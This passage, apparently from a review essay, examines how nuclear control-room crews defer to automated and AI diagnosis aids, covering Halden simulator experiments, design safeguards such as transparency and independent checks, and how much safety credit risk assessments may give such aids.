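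However, the objection is strong for an AI aid that gives advice. When the valve stuck, the software halted, which alerted the crew to a problem, but it never indicated that the valve was shut. Operators in an earlier process-control experiment also coped much better when an aid gave no answer than when it gave a wrong one. Because the Halden crews never received wrong advice, the result does not rule out that they would have deferred heavily to it.

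The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, the other half of the trade-off. The EDF test did, but with different people and a different simulator, so its results can't replace the missing measurement.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted the finding on situation awareness. After each run, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts'. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The 2024 critic added that ratings collected after a run may reflect what operators had worked out by then rather than what they knew when the fault occurred.

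The experimenters answered that the stuck valve recurred throughout each run, so operators kept updating what they knew about it. They had designed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure. In two earlier studies, scores on the eye-tracking measure had correlated with scores on an established awareness test, which supports that measure more than the questionnaire. The improvement is also less certain than it looks. The overall difference between the four degrees of automation was borderline (p = 0.05), although a test for a steady rise gave p = 0.01. The published statistics imply about 22 sets of answers, so the analysis seems to have treated members of the same crew as independent, although they had talked to one another throughout the run.

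By contrast, operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures as automation increased, and this trend was statistically clear. Wickens and colleagues argue that the experimenters gave it too little weight, since these questions were the most direct measure of being out of the loop. The experimenters replied that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could produce the same complaints. Both readings are possible. In the EGIS and Chinese experiments, students' self-ratings were a poor guide to what they knew, and there is no obvious reason to trust self-ratings more when they support the opposite conclusion.

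The last objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real loss of performance. The experimenters responded by adding comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. Automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The experimenters calculated that this larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. A large loss is therefore unlikely under these conditions, but the analysis could have missed a smaller one.

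Jamieson and Skraaning replied directly to Wickens and his colleagues in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and maintained their sceptical conclusion. The debate resumed in 2023 and 2024, when a journal published a new article by the pair with fifteen commentaries. A critic in that exchange suggested that crews would have expected a stuck valve after the first run, which could have hidden differences between the degrees of automation. The experimenters replied that the order of conditions was random and that, even in later runs, some crews never thought of closing the block valve.

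The critic also argued that the lumberjack effect describes a probability, so a few experiments that fail to find it don't refute it. She wrote that real accidents show the effect too, and cited a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58 per cent of them, the crew had lost track of what was happening. The list is evidence that this can happen to experienced professionals, but not that more automation makes it more likely, because it leaves out all the flights on which the same automation caused no trouble or prevented an accident.

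Another commentator conceded that experiments in his field, including his own, usually present failures at random and in a fixed proportion, so participants can't learn when the machine is likely to be wrong. He had seen people in aviation and defence learn which conditions their automation handled badly and watch it more closely in those conditions. Two NRC specialists agreed that simple multitasking experiments generally don't predict how people will perform with automation in complex process control.

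Jamieson and Skraaning make a good case against applying percentages or design rules from student experiments to a control room. Their Halden experiment also suggests that crews can use automated procedures without becoming much worse at handling a fault in the plant, at least when the software stops at the fault. Wickens and his colleagues are right that the experiment didn't test what happens when the software is wrong, so it doesn't support a supplier's claim that licensed crews will catch a false diagnosis.

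### When the software works but the system fails

The dispute about the valve is partly about what counts as an automation failure. In the later exchange, Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argued that definitions had been either too narrow or too broad, and proposed a classification. The two categories most relevant here are elementary and systemic failures. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error, broken hardware or a lost power supply. In a systemic failure, the automation may do exactly what its designers intended, but the result is wrong because of a bad sensor, a conflict with another automatic system or a situation outside its design.

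Their best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. A faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high, and flight-control software responded by repeatedly pushing it down. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) says that the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and a colleague at Idaho National Laboratory treat the crashes as a failure to make the automation's behaviour clear to the pilots.

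Skraaning describes a nuclear equivalent in which automation hides a plant fault while pursuing its own goal. Suppose a pipe carrying feedwater to a steam generator starts to leak. The automatic controller is designed only to keep the water level steady, so it opens the feedwater valve further to replace the lost water. The valve is normally 60 per cent open, and as the leak grows, the controller opens it by another five percentage points every hour. For eight hours the level stays normal, and an AI aid that monitors the level reports no problem. By then the valve is fully open, so the level begins to drop, and the crew has minutes to deal with a fault that has been developing for most of a shift.

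Nothing in the software had broken. More water was flowing towards the steam generator than was leaving it as steam, yet the level was not rising, so evidence of the problem was available. But an operator who checked the aid by looking at the level gauge would have found that the gauge matched the aid. If the aid had an elementary failure and showed a falling level, the same check would have exposed the mistake. Deference is therefore harder to prevent in a systemic failure, because the operator has to know which other reading is independent of the fault.

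Experiments seldom include failures of this sort. A review of 164 studies of automated driving found two that did. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) instead sort failures into four classes, and observe that operators care mainly about whether the automation still does its job. Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to each kind of failure, a point the 2024 critic made and Skraaning and Jamieson accepted.

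Researchers at Halden have built a compact laboratory around a simulator of a small modular reactor, a design that produces much less power than today's plants and is usually more automated. Skraaning explains that operators work there individually so that researchers can study how they handle systemic failures and test ways of helping them. This should give better evidence about the failures than the student experiments do, but it will not show whether a colleague would have noticed what one operator missed.

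Results are still scarce. IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs Halden's laboratories, lists a paper by Skraaning and colleagues, "Making Sense of Automation", for 14 October in its draft conference programme, *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026*, but the programme gives no findings. It also lists a study of what happens when operators lose the overview display they have been relying on. This failure is simple and obvious, so the study would be better evidence of how much operators depend on an aid than of whether they believe one that gives wrong information.

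Regulators face the same shortage of evidence. Developers of small reactors often say that automation will let them employ fewer operators, but the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority notes in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable operating data yet support this. In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated task of controlling a steam generator. High automation and a version called consensual operation worked best overall. This fits the part of the lumberjack effect in which more automation improves performance while it works properly, but choosing a degree of automation on this basis would also require results from runs in which the automation went wrong.

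### Crews already follow written guidance closely

Unlike students, licensed crews have also trained for years to follow written procedures, which affects deference. At Halden in 2014, each of the five crews in the study by Andersen et al. faced two simulated emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover.

In one emergency, two of the plant's three steam generators leaked. The second generator had a small leak, which a much larger rupture in the third soon masked. The rupture could also have explained the radiation readings from the second generator. To avoid releasing radioactive steam, a crew had to investigate those readings further, although the procedures did not tell them to.

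Only two of the five crews recognised both leaks. One kept several explanations open, asked for information about the second generator and made sure it got an answer. The other found out because a field worker, played by the experimenters, decided to call the control room and report it. Two more crews sent someone to take samples but never followed up. In the last crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor repeatedly suggested testing the second generator, but the supervisor believed that only one was leaking and the crew dropped the idea.

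A similar split appeared in the other emergency, in which coolant was leaking into a neighbouring building. Two crews tried hard to find the leaks, although the procedures did not require it, one made a limited attempt, and two did not try. Searching did not slow the crews' progress through the procedures. In a different Halden study, 67 per cent of the actions that crews took on their own judgement, outside the current step, had good consequences.

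These results suggest that a technical advisor may not protect a crew from a wrong diagnosis, since crews with an advisor did no better than crews without one. In the case above, the advisor had the right suspicion but could not get the supervisor to act on it. Five crews are too few to show that the role is useless, but the result shows that an independent assessment helps only if the person in charge acts on it.

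Andersen et al. describe their analysis as exploratory. The crews worked in a simulator of a foreign plant, so some of their mistakes may have come from habits that were sound at their own plant. The crew that did best with the steam generators scored only 2.5 out of 5 in the other emergency, so the differences don't simply separate good crews from bad ones. Following a procedure is usually right because specialists have tested it in advance against many accidents. Nobody has done such testing for a diagnosis that an AI aid produces during an emergency.

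Still, most crews settled on an explanation early and kept it, and many looked mainly for evidence to confirm it. An aid that names a fault in the first minute would supply that early explanation. If the aid displayed its diagnosis beside the official procedure, crews might give it some of the procedure's authority. But crews that trust procedures above everything else might ignore an aid that contradicted the procedures, even when the aid was right. The October 2026 programme lists a replication study of control-room decisions with computer-based procedures, which may show whether putting the steps on a screen changes how closely crews follow them.

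## Designing the aid, the procedures and the training to limit deference

A plant that installs an aid can try to limit deference through what the software does, what it displays, when its advice appears and how crews practise with it. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards with licensed crews and several others only with students or doctors. A few have not been tested.

A hypothetical leak shows where the aid, the procedures and the training could each work or fail. A tube cracks in one steam generator of a pressurised-water reactor, and coolant escapes into the steam side. The pressuriser level falls by one percentage point a minute from 55 per cent. The crew must trip the reactor at 20 per cent, so they have 35 minutes. A radiation monitor in the auxiliary building has drifted and reads high. The aid uses that monitor, so it wrongly reports a leak in the letdown line, a pipe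 that carries coolant to the auxiliary building for cleaning. Steam from the damaged generator carries radioactive gas to the condenser, where a monitor on the exhaust has set off an alarm. The aid isn't connected to that monitor, and an operator has silenced the alarm along with a dozen others.

If the crew believes the aid's diagnosis, they will shut the letdown line. Doing so also stops the normal flow of coolant out through that line, so the level steadies and the diagnosis looks right, but the tube is still leaking and the crack may grow.

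### Which tasks to give the machine

Engineers call this choice function allocation. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all NRC staff, reviewed the subject in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, narrowing 8,729 publications to 123. Nearly all those that discussed keeping people involved recommended leaving decisions to a person and giving routine work to the machine. Most favoured a moderate degree of automation, in which the software acts once a person approves, or acts and then gives the person a set time to intervene. Both arrangements give the software more control than an aid that only advises.

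This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. About 39 per cent of them were purely qualitative, and most of the qualitative frameworks are based on the same two earlier ones. The review also reports researchers' recommendations but does not estimate how much each arrangement helps.

An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, described in O'Hara and Higgins's report for the NRC, *Adaptive Automation* (2020), compared the options more directly. Students ran a simulated environmental control system with one of three kinds of software. The simplest guided their search for a fault. Another diagnosed the fault and recommended a response, and the most automated also carried out the response unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In a tenth of the trials, the software gave no help. Students who were used to the simplest version coped better with this, partly because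 the more automated ones had changed how students gathered information.

Software that guides the search might catch a misdiagnosed leak by sending an operator to compare radiation readings around the plant, but only if its list of places to look came from the plant's leak procedure rather than from the sensors connected to the aid. Software that proposes shutting the letdown line and waits for approval would probably let the error through, because the supervisor would be approving an action that fits the mistaken diagnosis. If the software's log shows that supervisors usually approve within two or three seconds, approval has become a formality, because they can't have looked at another instrument first.

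### Changing the division of work during a shift

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the software does as conditions change. The trigger may be an operator's command, a drop in performance, a rise in the number of tasks or a physical sign of strain, such as a change in heart rate. This is meant to help people when they are busy and keep them in practice the rest of the time. Every publication in Dickerson and colleagues' review that discussed keeping people involved favored a changing division of work over a fixed one.

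O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance but had mixed effects on workload and situation awareness. They found only one experiment that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people notice failures. In that experiment, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who were not professional pilots steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while software monitored the engines. After a period of monitoring the engines themselves, participants were about 66 per cent better at detecting failures of the automation.

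Switching between degrees of automation has drawbacks. In one experiment, people performed better when they made the changes themselves than when the software made them in response to their performance, but their workload was higher. Automatic changes take no effort but can interrupt a task, and in another experiment they made performance worse when people were already busy. If the signal that triggers a change hovers around its threshold, the software may switch back and forth. An operator who loses track of the current setting may also assume that the software is still doing a task that is now his.

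Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a ruptured steam generator tube. Isolating the damaged generator takes several quick steps, including stopping its feedwater and closing its main steam valve. Software could carry these out while the operator concentrates on decisions. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI agent with risk-based constraints to support procedures in digital control rooms.

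With the wrongly diagnosed leak, however, the burst of alarms would cause the software to take on more work while its diagnosis was wrong. Adaptive automation would be more likely to help beforehand, by making the crew diagnose some minor faults themselves in quiet periods. A plant could check the log to see how often the software hands work back, because the crew gets little practice if it almost never does.

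### What the screen shows

Transparent displays let operators see what automation is doing, why, and within what limits. Halden has tested such displays with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments. In the first two, crews performed better when displays revealed the workings of automation attached to individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block an action until conditions are right. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, also notes faster responses to minor and major upsets with component-level transparency.

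In the third experiment, software took over procedural actions and a dedicated display showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not appear. This may be because an operator can compare a controller's display with a physical effect, such as a valve opening further than usual, but has to follow a series of decisions to understand software that is working through a procedure. A diagnosis aid doesn't operate equipment, but its output also depends on a chain of reasoning, so its supplier can't assume that the results from the first two experiments apply to the aid.

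In the best-known general model for such displays, which comes from US military research, the display should show the software's goals, then its reasoning, then its predicted outcome. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, examined the tests of this model and judged it premature to accept it as validated. Performance improved as the model predicted in some tests but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and the few tests that measured situation awareness found small effects or none. The tests also differed in design, because different teams had put different information under the same heading.

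*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology that follows the order in which an operator would reason about an abnormal event. A yellow panel at the top shows the most likely diagnosis, followed by the time left before a trip. A plant diagram then shows in red the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. Finally, a table shows whether the plant meets the entry conditions for the matching abnormal procedure, with a warning if the software has found a faulty sensor. The operator can select any item to see the readings and trends behind it without changing screens, which should reduce workload, but Cho and Lee have yet to test the display with operators.

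This display could make a diagnosis of the wrong leak look well supported. The yellow panel lists the letdown line, the diagram colours it red, and the table shows that the level is falling and that radiation in the auxiliary building is high. The monitor has drifted too little for the software to detect a fault, so no warning appears. The same bad reading contributes to all of these items, so they don't independently confirm one another.

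The tube leak is second on the list of candidates, which opens only when the operator selects the yellow panel. That panel also has a button leading straight to the procedure, so a crew in a hurry could skip both the alternatives and the evidence. A safer version would always show the second candidate, together with the reading that best distinguishes it from the first. This would take up space and add a few seconds of reading to every diagnosis. The plant could then count how often crews look at that reading before they open the procedure.

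### Explanations, sources and confidence

An explanation is supposed to help the user find the flaw in bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students, who each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. An aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, it also showed how it had scored each vehicle. When the advice was wrong, the mistake was visible in this scoring, which might, for example, have left out a weather effect shown on the map. For about half the students, the aid also labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

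| What the students saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Brief explanation | 86% | 72% |
| Full explanation | 91% | 73% |
| "Somewhat confident" label | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" label | 91% | 64% |

The full explanation made students more willing to accept correct advice but barely better at rejecting wrong advice. They also decided about a second faster with it, which suggests that many took it as reassurance instead of checking it. They chose correctly on about 82 per cent of missions with the brief explanation (0.75 × 86 + 0.25 × 72) and 86 per cent with the full one, compared with about 83 per cent in unaided practice beforehand. The aid with a brief explanation therefore added little or nothing, although the students were still learning the task during practice.

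The confidence labels were accurate. "Highly confident" advice was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60 per cent. Students were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation if it carried the high label (36 per cent against 26 per cent). But fewer recommendations with that label were wrong, so students followed about 4 wrong ones in every 100 with the high label and about 10 in every 100 with the low one. The labels gave no net improvement in accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study of aircraft icing, in which updated confidence information made pilots less prone to automation bias, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

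Doctors have had similar trouble with explanations. In the trial with deliberately biased models, explanations did little to help even though they showed that a model was relying on irrelevant features. Malcom and Smith's example is low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these explanations were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate than without AI, according to Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its prediction, though that further gain was not statistically significant.

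Explanations do help in some settings. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation but also made them depend on it more. Some of the variation may come from how easily the user can check the explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* offers the hypothesis that AI helps when it points to something a clinician can inspect quickly, such as a mark on a scan, and helps less when checking its answer takes as much reasoning as working out the case from scratch. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* offers some support from chest X-rays. However, each X-ray in that experiment always came with the same advice, whether correct or incorrect, so some of the effect may be due to how hard particular images were.

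For a document assistant, the equivalent of a checkable explanation is a reference that opens at the relevant passage. An engineer who asks how long a pump may run with a warm bearing can then check within half a minute whether the cited limit is for the right model. References help only if staff open them, so a plant should track how often they do.

In the leak, the aid's explanation might be that the level is falling and radiation is high in the auxiliary building. Both statements match the control-room displays, and a confidence figure of 85 per cent would make the diagnosis even more persuasive. A list of the instruments that the aid did not use would be more helpful. If the list included the condenser exhaust, it would direct the operator to the reading that would show the diagnosis was wrong.

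### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to withhold the advice until the operator has recorded a diagnosis. The operator then has to look at the plant before seeing the advice, and any disagreement with the aid becomes obvious. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system either before or after they gave their own view. Wrong support affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments from January 2026, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong. The paper describes the evidence for having people decide before they see the advice as preliminary and calls for tests in other fields.

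Designers can slow people down in other ways. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people online and tested obstacles to answering quickly, such as checklists and timers. When the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, these obstacles improved performance more than explanations did. But participants disliked them, and plant staff who dislike an obstacle will look for a way around it.

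*A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*, by Kang of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), proposes making it harder for operators in nuclear control rooms to accept AI output automatically. The main design decision is when to show the AI's conclusion. The type and strength of the obstacle then depend on the state of the plant, the complexity of the information and the time available. The abstract, for a conference in July 2026, reports no test. IFE's draft programme lists a talk on the framework by Kang and a KAERI colleague for 14 October.

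It makes sense to adjust the delay to the time available. With 35 minutes before a trip, a crew can easily spend 90 seconds recording its own view, which takes 75 minutes a year at 50 diagnoses. But when feedwater fails and the reactor may trip within two minutes, that delay could use up the time needed to prevent the trip. Engineers who receive many warnings also lose more time. Spending three minutes on each of the 1,008 yearly warnings in the earlier example would take about 50 hours, so a plant might require a first judgement only when the aid classifies a warning as harmless or advises running a machine for longer.

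An operator could still misidentify the leak despite this safeguard. A reactor operator who sees a falling level and high radiation in the auxiliary building may independently choose the letdown line, and if the aid makes the same mistake, it will seem to confirm his view. He is more likely to catch the error if the form requires him to record radiation readings from the auxiliary building, the reactor building and the condenser exhaust before he names a leak. If first judgements are often "unknown", or if operators nearly always switch to the aid's answer when they disagree with it, withholding that answer is taking up time without producing independent judgement.

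### A separate check and a named person

A plant can also write an independent check into its procedures. For example, before the crew acts on the aid's leak diagnosis, the balance-of-plant operator reads the condenser exhaust monitor and the steam generator radiation monitors from the panel, not the aid's screen, and reports the values to the supervisor. The plant needs an up-to-date list of the aid's inputs so that procedure writers can choose instruments the aid doesn't use.

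Otherwise one bad reading could mislead both the aid and the person checking it.

The check also needs to be assigned to one person. Stein reports that people in experiments made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they felt personally accountable for the result. Only requiring them to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. In a team, each member may assume that somebody else has checked. The plant could therefore make the balance-of-plant operator, rather than the whole crew, responsible for confirming or disputing a leak diagnosis.

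People may defer to an automated aid even when they intend not to. Stein notes that some of the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning had earlier said they would not do so on such a warning alone. He also cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the losses partly to unwarranted trust in the system's identification of targets, and to training that put too little emphasis on checking it independently.

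In the leak, this safeguard has the best chance of success because the exhaust monitor gives direct evidence of a tube leak and takes less than a minute to read. It fails if the monitor is out of service, if the operator reports a normal value without looking, or if the supervisor dismisses the report, as one did with his crew's suspicions in the Halden experiment with two leaking steam generators. A plant can look for such failures in its records, for example by comparing reported values with those the plant computer stored at the same moment. The evidence for the safeguard is indirect because none of these studies tested such a required check with a nuclear crew and an AI aid. IFE's programme lists work on how operators check one another in control rooms that run several small reactors, where fewer people may be free to do so.

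### Training with a faulty aid, and practice without one

Stein reports that in aviation, training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, but doesn't eliminate it. O'Hara and Higgins recommend that operators learn how and why the automation may fail, how to recognise a failure from other displays, and how each person's job changes when one happens. They also describe an experiment by Ryser with trainee operators of a simulated methanol plant. Trainees who practised at several levels of automation understood the automation's role better than those who trained mainly by hand or mainly with high automation.

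Simulators can expose operators to more of the aid's errors than they would see in the plant. With the more reliable aid in the earlier example, an operator would meet one real error every 20 years on average. Four simulated errors a year would add 80 over the same period. This would take simulator time away from training for accidents and equipment failures. Too many simulated errors could also teach crews to reject good advice, so instructors would need to mix them with cases in which the aid is right but looks wrong.

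The type of failure simulated in training also matters. If the aid fails only by going blank, crews get no practice in questioning its advice. They might handle a real loss of the aid well and still accept the letdown diagnosis. A crew that has recently seen the aid confuse two leaks in the simulator has a reason to check the condenser exhaust.

Dickerson and colleagues note that US baggage screeners receive training images mixed in with real bags, so that they stay able to spot threats they almost never see. A plant could similarly test engineers who handle equipment warnings outside the control room, by occasionally labelling a failing machine's data as harmless and checking whether they object. The data would have to come from an old fault, and someone would have to reveal the test before anyone took a healthy machine apart. The method is unsuitable for a live control room, where a false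 diagnosis could lead to a real action.

Regular practice without the aid protects a different ability, reaching a diagnosis unaided. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an experiment in which an aid improved people's performance at a fast-moving decision task, though they still did worse than the aid would have done alone. When the researchers suddenly withdrew the aid, participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves. This failure to learn is a particular concern for new operators and engineers who have never worked without an aid. Experienced staff face the separate risk of losing a skill they already have.

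The evidence for that loss is thinner. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, the students who had trouble returning to manual work had used the most automated aid, which carried out the actions for them. Operators with an aid that only advises still carry out the actions themselves, so they are more likely to lose skill at diagnosis. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) lists loss of cognitive skill among the risks of relying on language models, and Stein expects review skills to weaken over months or years. Neither gives a rate of loss for licensed operators.

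A plant could begin to measure the loss of diagnostic skill by switching the aid off for some simulator sessions and recording how long each crew takes to identify a fault. If crews took six minutes to find a tube leak in the year before the plant introduced the aid and take eleven minutes without it two years later, they are losing the skill, even if they still find the leak in two minutes with the aid on.

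## Deciding how much safety credit an aid may receive

If crews make fewer mistakes with an aid than without it, a utility may want to lower the estimate of operator error in its safety analysis, which would reduce the calculated chance of an accident. Engineers call this taking credit for the aid. The utility could then use the calculated improvement to justify, for example, leaving a standby pump out of service for longer. If the credit is wrong, the plant loses real protection without a safety gain to offset it.

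### How human error enters a risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates accident frequency by accounting for equipment failures and human errors. Analysts start from an initiating event and trace how equipment and people might then fail. For each path that ends in core damage, they multiply the frequency of the event by the chance of each later failure, then add the results for all paths. For operator failures, they use a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task.

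Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam generator tube ruptures once in 250 years of operation. In 10 per cent of cases, the crew fails to isolate the damaged generator in time, and the remaining ways of cooling the core then fail once in 400. This sequence adds 0.004 × 0.10 × 0.0025, or one in a million, to the estimated yearly chance of core damage. Crediting an aid with halving the crew's error probability would cut that estimate to one in two million.

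Many error probabilities come from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system* (Lee, Kim and Seong, 2008) reproduces some of its values. A skilled operator with a normal workload misreads an analogue gauge about 3 times in 1,000, and a novice in a fast-moving emergency about 30 times in 1,000. An operator working through a long procedure skips any given item about 10 times in 1,000, or 3 times in 1,000 if the procedure has boxes to tick. Analysts therefore already give credit for better tools, such as a factor of about three for tick boxes, but an AI aid, unlike a tick box, can recommend the wrong action.

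Risk models also include errors that staff make before anything has gone wrong, such as maintenance that leaves a hidden fault in a standby pump. Andreas Bye, a researcher at Halden, says many analysts are discussing whether such errors will become more dominant. His *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) gives the use of AI in plant design as one possible reason. An aid that only engineers use can change this part of the model, for example by citing a running limit for the wrong pump.

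### The break-even point

A crew's error probability with an aid is an average over the occasions when the advice is right and those when it is wrong. If the aid is right with probability *r*, then:

aided error = *r* × (error when right) + (1 − *r*) × (error when wrong)

The aid reduces errors only if this is lower than the crew's error probability without it, which means:

*r* > (error when wrong − unaided error) ÷ (error when wrong − error when right)

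As an invented example, suppose that crews fail at a task 10 per cent of the time unaided, 2 per cent with right advice and 60 per cent with wrong advice. The aid then reduces failures only if *r*, the probability that its advice is right, exceeds 0.50 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.86. Right advice prevents 8 failures per 100 uses and wrong advice adds 50, so the aid has to be right more than six times for each time it is wrong.

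| Unaided error | Error when right | Error when wrong | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The second row shows that if safeguards such as an independent check halve the errors that follow wrong advice, a less reliable aid is still worth having. In the third row, crews have stopped checking and nearly always follow the aid. In the last row, the crew rarely fails without help, so correct advice can prevent few failures, and the aid must be very reliable to do more good than harm. Licensed crews are probably closer to this row than students are, at least for tasks they have practised.

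These thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful. But a crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis may isolate the wrong system and stop looking for the cause, while an unaided crew that fails may only be slow and still looking. Suppose the errors caused by wrong advice are ten times as harmful as ordinary ones. Of the 60 errors in 100 cases of wrong advice, the crew would have made 10 anyway, so the advice caused the other 50. The average harm per case, counted in ordinary errors, is then 0.10 + 0.50 × 10 = 5.10 with wrong advice, 0.02 with right advice and 0.10 without the aid. The aid is worth having only if 0.02 × *r* + 5.10 × (1 − *r*) is below 0.10, so *r* must exceed about 0.98.

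### Why an average can mislead

The value of *r* has to come from occasions when the crew has something to diagnose, because a diagnosis aid can have an excellent record just from correctly reporting "normal" for 8,000 hours a year. An average over those occasions can still hide poor performance on the ones that matter most. A model trained on recorded or simulated faults tends to fail on faults unlike them. Crews have usually not practised those faults either, so they need more help and are less able to recognise bad advice.

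The next table, also invented, separates the two kinds of event.

| | Familiar events | Unfamiliar events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Aid is right | 99% | 50% | 97% |
| Error when right | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| Error when wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 | |
| Unaided error | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Aided error | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Overall, the aid is right 97 per cent of the time and cuts the crew's errors by more than half, but in unfamiliar events it raises their error rate from 30 to 41 per cent. The aid increases the total risk if an error in an unfamiliar event is more than about 11 times as likely to damage the core as one in a familiar event. A ratio that high is plausible, since a few rare events can dominate the total, as two of the 74 US precursors did. An analyst should therefore estimate the aid's effect separately for each path in the model and give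 no credit on paths where nobody has tested it.

The aid and the crew can also fail together. Suppose the crew alone misdiagnoses 10 per cent of events and the aid 5 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5 per cent of events. But if a faulty sensor that both rely on misleads them in 3 per cent of events, both are wrong at least six times as often. Risk analysts call this a common-cause failure and routinely model it for equipment, such as two pumps with the same faulty part. The drifting radiation monitor in the earlier leak example was a failure of this kind. Analysts would not find the problem by collecting more data on the aid's average accuracy, but they might find it by listing the instruments the aid shares with the crew.

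### Attempts to estimate the numbers

In 2008, Lee and colleagues put assumed values into a model much like this one. They imagined a tube rupture at a Korean reactor whose pressuriser pressure sensors had all failed for the same reason, so the reactor did not trip automatically and an operator had to recognise the accident and trip it by hand. Their Bayesian belief network covered 15 instruments and four possible plant states, and revised the probability of each state as the operator read each instrument. They then added a diagnosis aid, computerised procedures, digital gauges and software that warned of inappropriate actions.

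| Reliability of the diagnosis and warning software | Skilled operator fails to trip the reactor | Novice fails to trip the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| No aids | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

Aids that were right 95 per cent of the time therefore made operators slightly worse. Linear interpolation between the results for 95 and 99 per cent puts the break-even point for a skilled operator near 96 per cent. The diagnosis aid did more harm when used without the other tools, raising a skilled operator's failure rate from 1.7 to 2.9 per cent at 95 per cent reliability. The break-even point is high mainly because the unaided operator seldom fails (see the last row of the first table).

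The results depend heavily on assumptions about deference. Lee and colleagues assumed that a skilled operator would spot a wrong diagnosis half the time and a novice 30 per cent of the time. Results from the experiments with planted errors varied too much to provide a single figure to replace these. The team also assigned the aid a fixed reliability rather than calculating it from the sensors it would read, although failed sensors are central to the scenario. They modelled one operator rather than a crew and described the model as a feasibility study. The model is useful for showing that a fairly reliable aid can do harm, but no plant could rely on it for error probabilities.

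In a newer study, *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 reported events at Chinese plants from 2021 to 2025. They found interface problems, such as a confusing label or layout, in 42.6 per cent. The odds that staff had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when the interface was at fault, though the relative increase in probability is smaller. If staff departed from procedures in 30 per cent of events with a sound interface, the odds ratio implies about 50 per cent with a faulty one.

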